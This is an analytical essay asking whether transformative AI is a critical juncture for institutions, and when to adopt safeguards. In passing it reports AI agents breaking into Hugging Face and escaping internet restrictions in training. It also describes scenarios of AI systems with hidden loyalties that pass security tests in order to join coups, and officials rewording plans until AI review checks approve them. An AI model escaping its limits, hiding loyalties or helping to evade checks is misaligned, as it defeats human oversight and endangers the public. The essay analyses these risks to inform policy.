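Almost none of this evidence tests Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that a common shock turns small differences into large ones. In Dell's study, the Spanish drafted men from communities on only one side of a line, so the communities did not face a common shock and the difference between them was large from the start. The settler mortality study also starts with large differences, such as those between Australia and the Congo, most of which the colonisers created.

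Part of the 2002 reversal study comes closer. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson used industrial output in a handful of former colonies to test whether good institutions became more valuable as industrial technology spread from Britain, an interaction test like the one for Atlantic trade. They found that countries with better institutions gained more from the new opportunities. The industrial revolution is a good candidate for a shared shock, but the sample is small and contrasts countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia with India, so the test cannot show that slight differences would have been enough to make countries diverge.

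## Is transformative AI a critical juncture?

Transformative AI means AI whose effects on the economy and politics would be comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. If it came, it would reach most countries at about the same time, much as the plague did. That would make it a common shock, but some large shocks leave political arrangements largely unchanged. AI's effects so far are much smaller than those of the Industrial Revolution, so calling it a critical juncture is partly a forecast.

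### Who makes the claim, and how firmly

In his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu says only that AI "can even be interpreted as a critical juncture", and he mostly treats it as a continuation of earlier automation. He divides American society into two groups, with capital owners, managers and highly skilled workers in the first and less educated workers in the second, and argues that the first group gained in two steps after about 1980. First, unions weakened and managers came to think it acceptable to hold down wages to benefit shareholders. Then firms developed technologies that suited the stronger group. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the US wage structure since 1980.

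AI could continue this trend or reverse it. Acemoglu calls it excessive automation when firms replace people who would be more productive for the money. The economy then produces less than it could, and most workers lose. If developers instead build AI that makes workers more productive, output rises and more people share the gains. In the lecture's diagram, the better-off group gets slightly less from this pro-worker path than from excessive automation, so the people who choose between the two paths may not choose the one that is better for society. Acemoglu thinks the effects of institutional differences "could be amplified" by AI, but he does not estimate by how much.

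*Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) makes a firmer claim, that AI "will certainly present another critical juncture" if models keep improving as they have for the past three years. It gives four reasons to expect countries to diverge. First, AI affects sectors differently, so countries with different industries will adapt differently. Second, AI moves faster than the law, so rules that predate it determine how a society first handles it. Third, access is very unequal. The United States and China have more than 80 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while 2.2 billion people are still offline. Fourth, governments disagree about what AI is. The United Arab Emirates has spent heavily on it as a way to industrialise, while Britain set up an institute to test it for dangers. In general, the paper expects institutions to diverge more if AI develops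 faster and its capabilities are more concentrated.

The argument about slow laws fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory best. Nagar and Eaves cite a 2024 study of deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos). American social media platforms removed deepfakes reported for copyright infringement but left up those reported for violating privacy, because US law gave the platforms a reason to act only on copyright complaints. This distinction had mattered little to most people before AI made deepfakes easy to produce.

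The arguments about access and beliefs are less relevant to the theory. A country without advanced chips or reliable internet gets a weaker or later shock, as eastern Europe may have during the plague. If it falls far behind, that would not show that a small difference had grown into a large one. The rule about concentration could also be wrong, because countries may become more alike if a few companies supply the whole world with the same products on the same terms.

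### How large is the shock so far?

One of the lowest estimates of AI's economic effect comes from Acemoglu himself. He expects AI to raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by about 0.55 per cent over the next decade, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*. The reasoning behind the estimate is simple:

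productivity gain ≈ share of tasks AI takes over × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI affects about 5 per cent of tasks and the average saving is 14.4 per cent, as studies of early generative AI suggest, the gain is about 0.7 per cent. Acemoglu's figure is lower because those studies mostly covered easy, well-defined tasks.

Acemoglu (2026) acknowledges in *Not All Is Well with AI* that the figure for the saving is probably out of date. He thinks the saving is larger now that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have improved. If AI took over 15 per cent of tasks and saved 30 per cent on each, the gain would be 4.5 per cent, about eight times his estimate. He also cites a 2024 OECD estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year, or roughly 2.5 to 6 per cent over a decade.

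Economic historians such as Nicholas Crafts estimate that British productivity grew by well under 1 per cent a year in the first decades of the Industrial Revolution, so the modest size of even the larger figures does not rule out a change on that scale. Growth is also a poor measure of political effect. Profits from Atlantic trade were small relative to western Europe's economy but large enough to pay for armies.

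Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for expecting slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish inventing better models from building useful products, and both from adopting those products and reorganising work around them. The later stages are slow. Factories, for example, could buy electric motors for decades before most owners redesigned their buildings to make good use of them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people remaining in control. If they are right, governments could adapt mostly by layering new rules on old ones and converting existing agencies, and the theory of critical junctures would explain less of what happens.

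The evidence from 2026 partly supports them. Models have improved quickly. The research organisation METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time, judged by how long they take a skilled person. Nagar and Eaves say this length doubles every seven months, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Acemoglu praises recent progress in coding and mathematical proofs, but he sees little evidence of wide adoption outside coding and says that employment in customer service has barely changed (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*). Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that there was no widespread displacement of workers, though employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent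 below that of their peers.

An incident in July 2026 fits the normal technology view less well. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent can do this kind of damage before most firms have adopted AI, so AI could cause a sudden shock even if adoption is slow.

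Despite his low estimate, Acemoglu signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers warned that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could cause a larger transformation than the Industrial Revolution in much less time. The two positions are compatible because the statement is about what could happen. Acemoglu thinks very large productivity gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and he doubts that it is near. The Logic reported that at a conference in Toronto he called a slow productivity boom "good news" for anyone who wants to regulate AI companies, but said that AGI would mean "goodbye to democracy". Whether he would call AI a critical juncture therefore depends largely on how close he thinks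 AGI is.

### Applying the checklist

The checklist for identifying junctures in advance can only be applied to a named institution. The two institutions that matter most here are the rules for companies that develop the most capable models and the arrangements through which workers bargain for a share of economic output.

The political constraints on regulating AI developers have probably loosened. After the Hugging Face incident, US lawmakers proposed requiring developers to be able to shut down a model that poses a severe risk. In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The European Union's new powers over developers are weaker evidence because they come from a law passed in 2024 and took effect on a date fixed in advance.

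Expectations about AI can loosen constraints before the technology does. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) uses "social singularity" to mean a break in social life that people cause by acting on the belief that very powerful AI is coming. This idea resembles the proposal to identify junctures by how much people disagree about future institutions. By that standard, an AI juncture could begin even if AGI never arrived.

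There is less sign of loosening for workers. Acemoglu warns that there could be a revolution if 30 or 40 per cent of new graduates could not find jobs, but nothing on that scale has happened. The employment gap for young workers may be an early sign, though it has not yet changed how firms and workers bargain.

Real alternatives have backers in Europe. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have asked EU leaders to use every power in the law and to check developers' claims instead of relying on companies' own reports. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. These plans have determined opponents. When the EU announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies.

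The pro-worker path has eminent supporters but few concrete plans. One of Acemoglu's examples is a tool that helps electricians diagnose unfamiliar faults, and he gives several reasons why the market undersupplies such tools. US taxes favour investment in machines over investment in people. Large technology companies make their money by selling software to other large companies, which mostly want to automate. The technology companies also know little about trades like electrical work, and start-ups that might do better often plan to sell themselves to those same companies. Acemoglu proposes tax changes, limits on the largest companies and a stronger voice for workers, but he told Lichtenberg that "we haven't articulated a reasonable alternative" to what the AI companies offer. The screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and won rules on the use of AI are a rare case of workers with a specific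 demand and the means to press it.

Both infrastructure and economic interests could make the outcome of an AI transition hard to reverse. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, argues that data centres and their supply chains make it costly to change course because they are expensive and last a long time. This effect is limited, because owners expect to replace the chips inside data centres within about six years. The people who depend on AI are likely to be a stronger force. Jedlička expects employees, suppliers and investors to form a bloc that defends AI's expansion, which is the kind of feedback Pierson describes.

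The EU's rules are less entrenched so far. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Legislators have already postponed the rules for high-risk uses, before many companies had reorganised to comply. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for enforcement, thinks the first three to six months are likely to "set the tone for years". That is plausible, since companies will learn how seriously to take the regulator, but a campaigner for enforcement also has reason to stress the importance of the early months.

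On this evidence, the rules for AI developers may be at a critical juncture, although it is unclear what would make a new settlement last. There is no good reason yet to think that workers' bargaining power is at one.

### Divergence, or different first steps?

If AI amplifies differences between countries, government responses are one of the first places to look for evidence. By December 2026, the main powers had clearly different AI rules.

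| Government | Earlier approach to technology | Main AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Safety standards for products sold across the single market | Binding duties for model developers, with fines |
| United States | Few federal rules for software companies | A voluntary accord between the White House and leading AI companies, September 2026 |
| California | Often legislates before Congress, as on car emissions | Developers of the largest models must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
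| China | State control of online content | Binding rules on deepfakes, adopted in 2022, and on generative AI, adopted in 2023 |

Illinois took a narrower approach in 2025 and barred AI systems from providing therapy.

Each government mostly extended what it was already doing. This is good evidence of path dependence in Acemoglu's sense but weak evidence of amplification, because the gap between China and the European Union was already very large in 2020 and nobody has measured whether it has grown.

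The EU's enforcement is also at an early stage. Since 2 August its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In late August it sent its first formal requests for information. Some concerned safety, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed as a result. If the Commission only asks questions, its enforcement may have much the same effect as a voluntary accord.

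Some changes have also brought governments closer together. The EU has moved towards the American position for now by postponing its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, while US states have moved towards the European one. The Commission hopes the midterm results will make a global agreement easier. A few votes in Congress could remove many of the differences that exist in 2026, so it is too early to call them a divergence.

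Britain and Ireland would make a better test than Europe and China. They have similar legal traditions and closely linked economies, but Britain voted to leave the EU in 2016 by 52 per cent to 48. If about one voter in fifty had switched sides, the AI Act would probably apply in both countries. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right that critical junctures amplify small differences, the two countries could treat, say, job applicants rejected by an AI system increasingly differently. The gap may stay small, however, because companies that sell in both countries may find it cheaper to follow EU rules in both.

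### Workers after the plague, and after AI

Nagar and Eaves open with the textbook comparison, the Black Death, but AI may affect workers in the opposite way. The plague made labour scarce, and English lords could not hold wages down for long. If AI can do more of the work, employers will need fewer people.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of labour coercion shows what this might change. In the earlier example, the harvest was worth 10 and the peasant could get 6 elsewhere, a gap of 4. If AI only lowered what a worker could earn elsewhere, from 6 to 3, the gap would widen to 7 and employers would have more reason to coerce. But if AI also did most of the work, and a person's effort was worth only 4, the gap would shrink to 1. Employers would have little reason to coerce workers they hardly needed, and workers would be free to leave but would gain nothing by threatening to.

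*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) generalises this worry. It argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them to pay taxes, fight wars, work and buy things. As AI systems replace people in these roles, institutions could stop serving human interests, even if no AI system seizes power and nobody plans the change. This would reverse the process that widened suffrage in Britain, where strikes and protests led elites to share power.

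Jedlička thinks this scenario leaves out resistance. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, English farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and the people AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He expects conflict between groups that depend on AI and groups that lose from it, with different results in different countries. His objection is sound within its limits, and such conflict would make a critical juncture more likely than a smooth decline would, because several sides could win.

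However, the Luddites lost. Acemoglu points out that real wages in Britain stagnated or fell for decades after industrialisation began, and that workers did better only from the 1830s, after political reform, labour organisation and a change in the direction of technology. By then factories needed large numbers of workers, who could threaten to stop production, whereas people whom AI had fully replaced could not.

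People whose labour was no longer scarce would still have votes, which are a form of de jure power. The midterm elections suggest that voters can make politicians pay attention to AI. It is less clear how long de jure power lasts without de facto power behind it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) imagines a future in which elections continue but representatives merely approve what AI systems recommend. In its simulation, people permanently lose the capacity to contest such decisions within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and should not be treated as forecasts.

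### A shock with owners

No one controlled the spread of the plague in 1348, but a few companies decide how fast AI develops and what it is for, and they also lobby the governments that regulate them. Acemoglu notes that seven technology companies make up 60 per cent of the value of the NASDAQ, and that industry produces most of the leading research on AI. He regards the largest AI companies as a nearly perfect example of an extractive business.

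This changes the prediction of his model of political losers. In the earlier example, a patient elite with a 50 per cent risk of losing power blocked the change, because blocking was worth 10 and allowing it 9.3. Suppose AI also improves the elite's surveillance and lets it police with fewer officers, so that the risk falls to 10 per cent. Allowing the technology is then worth about 11.5, so the elite adopts it. A government that expects AI to strengthen its rule lacks the reason Russia's rulers had for holding back railways, and it need not share power to obtain the economic gains. New technology could then arrive quickly while institutions became more extractive.

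### Too few independent cases

The most advanced AI development is concentrated in the United States and China, so only two countries' institutions shape the technology at its source. If one became more inclusive and the other more extractive, there would be hundreds of possible explanations and no way to choose among them. Many more countries will use AI, but if they rely on models from the same few suppliers, 190 countries may amount to only a few independent cases, as with Conley and Kelly's simulated towns.

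American states may be more useful for research. They have similar institutions and access to the same AI products, and they are already passing different AI laws. Researchers could measure their institutions now and check later whether small differences have grown. The comparison could fail if Congress overrides state laws or if companies adopt one policy for the whole country.

### Laws that stop working

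AI could also change institutions without any government choosing to change them, through what Hacker calls policy drift. American employers and workers together pay a Social Security tax of 12.4 per cent on wages, up to a yearly limit. If AI reduced wages from 60 to 50 per cent of national income, and we ignore the limit, the tax would bring in 6.2 per cent of national income instead of 7.4. The pension system would lose a sixth of its revenue relative to the economy without any change in the law.

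Other laws assume that a person makes the decisions. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, observes that Acemoglu has mostly studied AI as a factor of production, like a machine, whereas AI agents pursue goals and make choices within organisations. A rule that makes managers responsible for supervising their staff gives little guidance on a thousand agents working faster than any manager can read. Similarly, the law could still fully protect the right to strike even if strikes no longer cost employers much. Researchers who looked for a critical juncture by counting new laws would miss these changes.

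## When safeguards matter if AI is a critical juncture

People who regard AI as a critical juncture often conclude that governments should adopt safeguards early, before some people gain power from AI. These safeguards are rules, rights and organisations that keep people able to influence and correct how companies and governments use AI. They argue that the institutions a country has when a shock arrives shape its response, that choices are easier to make during the juncture than afterwards, and that the people who gain power from AI may later be able to block any correction.

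The historical evidence is strongest for the claim about existing institutions. In the Atlantic trade data, countries that already limited their rulers gained much more from the boom, and in 2026 most governments responded to AI by extending what they were already doing. Nagar and Eaves add that doing nothing is also a choice, because laws written before AI then apply by default. But none of the Atlantic trading countries had prepared for Atlantic trade. England's merchants benefited from a Parliament that had existed for centuries for other reasons. The Atlantic evidence therefore supports maintaining courts, legislatures and elections more directly than it supports passing new laws about AI.

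The claim that choices become harder to make over time rests on increasing returns, as in Pólya's urn and Peel's income tax. The logic is sound, but nobody has measured how quickly the difficulty grows for laws about technology, and most of the statistical evidence for very long-run institutional effects weakened when Conley and Kelly corrected for geography. A choice that is easy to make can also be easy to undo, as the American child tax credit and the EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI showed.

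The claim that winners will block correction rests mainly on Acemoglu's model of political losers. Venice fits this claim, but the American Progressive Era does not, because reform followed the concentration of wealth.

AI could make that kind of recovery harder. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* describes three ways a small group could use advanced AI to stage a coup, even in an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build systems with hidden loyalties, such as military robots that pass every security test and later join a coup. Or a few senior officials could keep the best capabilities in planning, weapons design, persuasion and hacking to themselves. Past rulers needed the cooperation of people who could refuse, so history provides little evidence about rulers who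 don't need it.

Even if all three claims are right, an early safeguard also has to be well designed and survive until people need it. The claims alone therefore don't justify passing whatever safeguards a country can pass today.

### MacAskill and the very long run

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a more ambitious argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. He argues that some events likely to happen within our lifetimes could have effects that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's existence, that these effects would depend on how the events went, and that we could predict whether they would make the future better or worse. He is responding to the view that preventing human extinction affects the distant future but the effects of most other efforts "wash out" over time.

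MacAskill is wary of the term "lock-in" because it suggests a state that nobody can leave, which would exclude a society whose rulers could change it but never will. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society is locked in once people have become much less uncertain about how it will turn out in the long run. Lock-in so defined comes in degrees and is close to strong path dependence.

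He argues that societies have kept changing for reasons that technology could remove. Rulers die, and they cannot choose their successors' values or make institutions obey them after their death. Accidents, rebellions and foreign rivals also upset their plans.

MacAskill's main example of a technology that would give rulers more control is an institution enforced by AGI. Suppose one country or alliance dominates the world and wants to keep its constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to treat enforcing it as its goal, then gives the AGI the means to do so, for instance by building all police and military robots to obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack can destroy it. It periodically reloads the original to check whether the goals of newer versions have changed. He compares this to being able to summon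 the ghost of James Madison whenever Americans disagree about what their constitution means. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify how the other's systems worked.

Other technologies could have similar effects. Rulers might live indefinitely, or copy their minds into computers. Governments might choose the values of the next generation, most of whom could be AI systems. People might alter their own minds so that no evidence could make them give up a belief.

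Disruption could also become rarer. Inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once there was little left to invent, and a single dominant power would have no rivals to displace it. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that whoever held a territory first would keep it. MacAskill thinks this may be true of other star systems, which would make the first years of space settlement unusually important. Research on colonial institutions offers no evidence about such a claim, and several of the technologies involved may never exist.

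### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill does not think a government would need all of this technology at the start. A new world government might at first be able to secure its power for only ten years. If it used those years to secure another 20, those 20 to secure another 40, and so on, it could make its control permanent. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone had the means to make an institution permanent.

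A calculation with invented numbers shows what this requires. Suppose a government has a 10 per cent risk of losing power in each stage, and each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, starting at ten years. Ten stages take 10,230 years, far longer than any state has lasted. The government has a 35 per cent chance of surviving them all, and that chance falls towards zero as the stages continue. If the risk also halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the government has an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. The argument therefore depends on how much each period of control reduces the risk in the next. Historians don't have this quantity, which they would also need to measure the strength of a vicious circle.

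### How likely does MacAskill think this is?

MacAskill says he is not confident that such events will happen. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. His estimate would fit either a one-in-three chance of an event that settled everything or an event that was certain to happen but settled much less. A one-third fall in variance narrows the standard deviation by only about 18 per cent.

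Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary for its newsletter, puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than one in three. An intelligence explosion here means a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, and the estimate is the author's own judgement. For AGI, the summary cites crowd forecasts from the site Metaculus, which at the time gave 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100 on one definition.

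An obvious objection is that nothing in politics has ever lasted this way. MacAskill replies that politics could still settle, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it lands in a slot. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) had already questioned an earlier version of this idea, from a book that compared society to molten glass. The review found it contentious that society is unusually easy to shape now, that people can shape future values, and that history shows societies starting out malleable and then becoming rigid. Some of the cases above, such as Venice, do show early openness followed by closure. But Maseland's evidence on Africa suggests that even large colonial legacies can fade within decades.

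A reader of the newsletter asked what would happen if several of these long-lived powers had conflicting values. Competition would then select among them, and the future might be no more settled than the course of evolution. Others argued that a power that froze its values would lose to rivals that could still adapt. MacAskill's mechanisms avoid this only if one group dominates or defence is much easier than attack.

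Another critic accepted that such events could have very lasting effects but saw no evidence that anyone could tell whether the effects would be good or bad. Immortal people, for instance, might learn from their mistakes. MacAskill gives a reason to expect bad effects from dictators at least, since people who seize absolute power are unusually likely to be cruel and need never hear an opposing argument.

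The decay of past institutions is only weak evidence against MacAskill, and the survival of old ones is weak evidence for him, because his mechanisms would remove the causes of decay. His AGI-enforced constitution also needs an AI that reliably keeps the goal its makers gave it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not stay inside their test. The argument deserves some weight because the stakes are high, but a case for early safeguards should not depend on it.

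### The case for waiting

In 1980 David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can control it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that change has become "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming". One of his examples was the car. When a British royal commission studied it early in the twentieth century, the most serious problem seemed to be dust from unsealed roads.

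Collingridge thus agreed that acting early is easier, but pointed out that early choices are less informed. The EU's AI Act illustrates this. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, contained no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, while legislators were still negotiating, so they were able to add them. If they had passed the law faster, it would not have covered the most important systems.

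Bad early rules can last. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required steam vehicles on public roads to travel at walking pace behind a man carrying a red flag. Parliament soon relaxed the details but kept the walking escort for light motor vehicles until 1896, by which time French and German makers were already selling cars.

Early rules may also protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. A $5 million audit would take a fifth of the revenue of a start-up earning $25 million, but less than 1% of the revenue of a company earning billions. Large firms also have the lawyers to influence the details of the rules, as Kolko thought American corporations had done in the Progressive Era. A safeguard that leaves three companies in the market instead of ten could worsen the concentration of power that worries Acemoglu.

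Governments can also learn from one another. Nagar and Eaves expect that if AI improves slowly and spreads quickly, countries will have time to adapt and to copy what works elsewhere. A small country might reasonably watch how the EU enforces its AI law before writing its own.

Waiting to regulate AI helps, however, only if governments learn more in the meantime. The companies that build AI hold much of the information governments want, and governments will not learn it by waiting if they have no right to ask for it. Rules on reporting and access are therefore an exception to Collingridge's dilemma, because they produce the knowledge needed to write later rules. American senators from both parties, including Mark Kelly and Josh Hawley, have asked for better federal data on AI's effects on the workforce. Collecting it would cost little and would not commit anyone to a particular policy.

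### Comparing acting now with waiting

The table compares the two choices using invented numbers. A good rule requires both that the legislature pass it and that its design be sound.

| Choice | Chance of enactment | Chance of good design | Chance of a good rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Wait, and opponents gain a lot of power | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Wait, and opponents gain a little power | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |

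Better knowledge raises the chance of good design from 0.5 to 0.8 in both versions of waiting, but waiting is the better choice in only one. Waiting and acting now are equally good when the later chance of enactment is 0.5, because waiting then has a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 chance of success, the same as acting now. If the wait is five years, the chance of enactment can fall by about 9 per cent a year before waiting becomes the worse choice. If the same knowledge arrives in two years, it can fall by about 21 per cent a year.

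The theory of critical junctures does not provide this rate. If choices made during a juncture last unusually long, a good rule becomes more valuable and a bad rule more damaging, but that does not determine how soon to choose. The junctures in the Colliers' study of Latin America lasted long enough for a government to learn a lot before acting. Rules can also become more likely to pass during a juncture. American lawmakers proposed tougher rules after the Hugging Face incident, and Sweden's elite conceded general suffrage only after riots.

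The table also assumes that a country gets only one attempt. If a failed or badly designed first law doesn't change the later chance, acting now and trying again if necessary gives 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.48, or 0.69, against 0.48 for waiting. Acting early is then better whatever happens to the opponents. Waiting can be better only if the first attempt makes the second harder, for example because a weak law persuades voters that the matter is closed.

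Bad rules can do harm, but in the table they count as no worse than having no rule. Acting now produces a bad rule 40 per cent of the time, whereas waiting does so 6 per cent of the time if opponents gain a lot of power. Even in that case, with one attempt, waiting becomes the better choice once a bad rule does about half as much harm as a good rule does good.

Drafting can begin before anyone decides when to legislate. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting early on designing institutions for new problems, such as the rights of digital beings. If preparation raised the chance of designing safeguards well now from 0.5 to 0.6, acting now would do as well as the better version of waiting. A finished draft is also useful in a crisis, as the Justice Department's proposals were in 2001.

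### Three questions for each safeguard

Some safeguards lose more from delay than others, so no single answer on timing suits them all. For each one, it helps to ask whether delay would strengthen its opponents, whether knowledge will improve, and whether the legislature could revise the rule later. The answers below are judgements that better evidence could change.

| Safeguard | Does delay strengthen opponents? | Will knowledge improve? | Can the rule be revised? |
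|---|---|---|---|
| Audit laws | Somewhat | A lot | Yes, if a regulator sets the tests |
| Compute monitoring | Somewhat | Yes | Yes, though hardware takes years to replace |
| Voting rights | Possibly a lot | Little | With difficulty, on purpose |
| Labour rights | Yes, if employers need fewer workers | Some | Usually |
| Limits on police and military AI | A lot | Some | Limits are easy to lift, but capabilities are hard to remove |

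Audit laws are best split into a right of access and a set of tests. A legislature can give outside inspectors the right to examine models and demand records before anyone knows which tests work, and using that right helps inspectors find out. The tests will go out of date, so the legislature should leave them to a regulator who can change them each year. The right of access is of little use without staff to exercise it, and the EU's unit is small.

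Compute monitoring tracks the large stocks of chips that companies need to train the most capable models. It would help countries verify an agreement to slow down, since data centres are easier to observe than software. Governments outside the United States also have some leverage for now, because Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of the chip supply chain. But better software may allow large gains without more chips, and then a threshold based on compute would miss dangerous models. This would be policy drift in Hacker's sense. The EU's main threshold is 10²⁵ calculations in training, and the Commission can change it without a new law. It is therefore reasonable to start monitoring early, provided that nobody treats the threshold as permanent.

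The case for acting early is stronger for voting rights. Nobody needs a better understanding of AI to know that citizens should be able to remove a government, and a government that depended less on its citizens' work and taxes would have less reason to keep their votes meaningful. Still, written protections can become outdated, so they need maintenance even when they are enacted early. The US Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states to get federal approval before changing their election rules. Congress renewed this requirement in 2006 without updating the formula that selected the states, and in 2013 the Supreme Court struck the formula down, partly because it relied on decades-old data.

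Labour rights are harder to judge because nobody knows how far AI will reduce the need for workers. Workers who can still stop production could use that power to gain rights that do not depend on it, such as seats on company boards or a share in profits. Crowds did something similar when they used a temporary threat to win the vote. Board seats would help workers even if AI replaced very few of them, so uncertainty is a weak reason to delay.

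Delay is most harmful for limits on police and military AI, because the agencies that acquire the tools also acquire the means to resist restrictions. Trials will teach governments more about error rates, but even a perfectly accurate surveillance system could help a ruler hunt down opponents. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and having more than one branch of government oversee it. The EU's AI Act does not cover military systems.

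The main argument against limits on AI is that a country that accepts them may fall behind a rival that does not. This is a serious objection to unilateral limits on military AI. It is much weaker for policing, since preventing police from tracking every citizen's face does not make a country easier to invade.

### Rules with an expiry date

MacAskill suggests making major new laws expire unless the legislature renews them, so that governments can act early without making a mistake permanent. Thomas Jefferson held that every law should lapse after 19 years, because one generation had no right to bind the next. The satellite network Intelsat began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones five years later. Forethought argues that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

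An expiry date favors whoever holds power when it arrives. When Congress passed the Patriot Act, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The expanded child tax credit from the pandemic, whose beneficiaries had far less influence, lapsed. A sensible rule would be to put expiry dates on powers, so that the police or the army must ask for them again, but not on the limits to those powers. Some rules would be hard to classify, but whether a limit lapses or continues by default matters if AI strengthens the people who want it to lapse.

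### Promises by companies

Companies can adopt safeguards faster than legislatures can, and can drop them just as fast. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

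The promise lasted about two and a half years. It was easy to keep when models were weak, but by 2026 a pause could have meant losing customers and influence to competitors. Anthropic can fairly argue that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful companies carried on. But a pledge that depends on what other companies do needs someone who can bind them all, and no single company can. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 does not solve this problem, because nobody can enforce it in court.

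OpenAI, by contrast, did pause in 2026. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that the company had stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, and OpenAI then announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

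These pauses were costly, and no law required them. They show that a company may stop after something has gone wrong, which a sceptic might not have predicted. But OpenAI decided when each pause began and what would end it, and each one followed an incident, whereas a safeguard meant to prevent the first serious accident has to work before one happens.

### When the government changes

Laws are harder to drop than company promises, but a later government can still turn them to other purposes. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, modelled mathematically how this could happen in public administration. One government brings AI into its offices and, to keep it lawful, adds standard criteria, records and checks that either pass a decision or flag it for review. If a successor with worse intentions inherits the system, its officials can submit a plan to punish opponents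 and reword whatever the checks flag until the plan passes. Before AI, they would have had to persuade many human officials, some of whom might have refused or told a journalist.

The model distinguishes open abuse, which breaks the rules, from quiet abuse, which stays within them. The chance that quiet abuse succeeds is

1 − exp(−(baseline + exposure × scale × standardisation))

Scale is the share of decisions that go through the AI system, and standardisation is how uniform and predictable the checks are. This example uses invented values of 0.1 for the baseline, 1 for exposure and 0.8 for scale. The chances of open abuse in the table are also invented, but they fall quickly at first and then more slowly, as Peterson assumes.

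| Standardisation | Open abuse succeeds | Quiet abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 64% |
| Half | 15% | 39% | 48% |
| Full | 0% | 59% | 59% |

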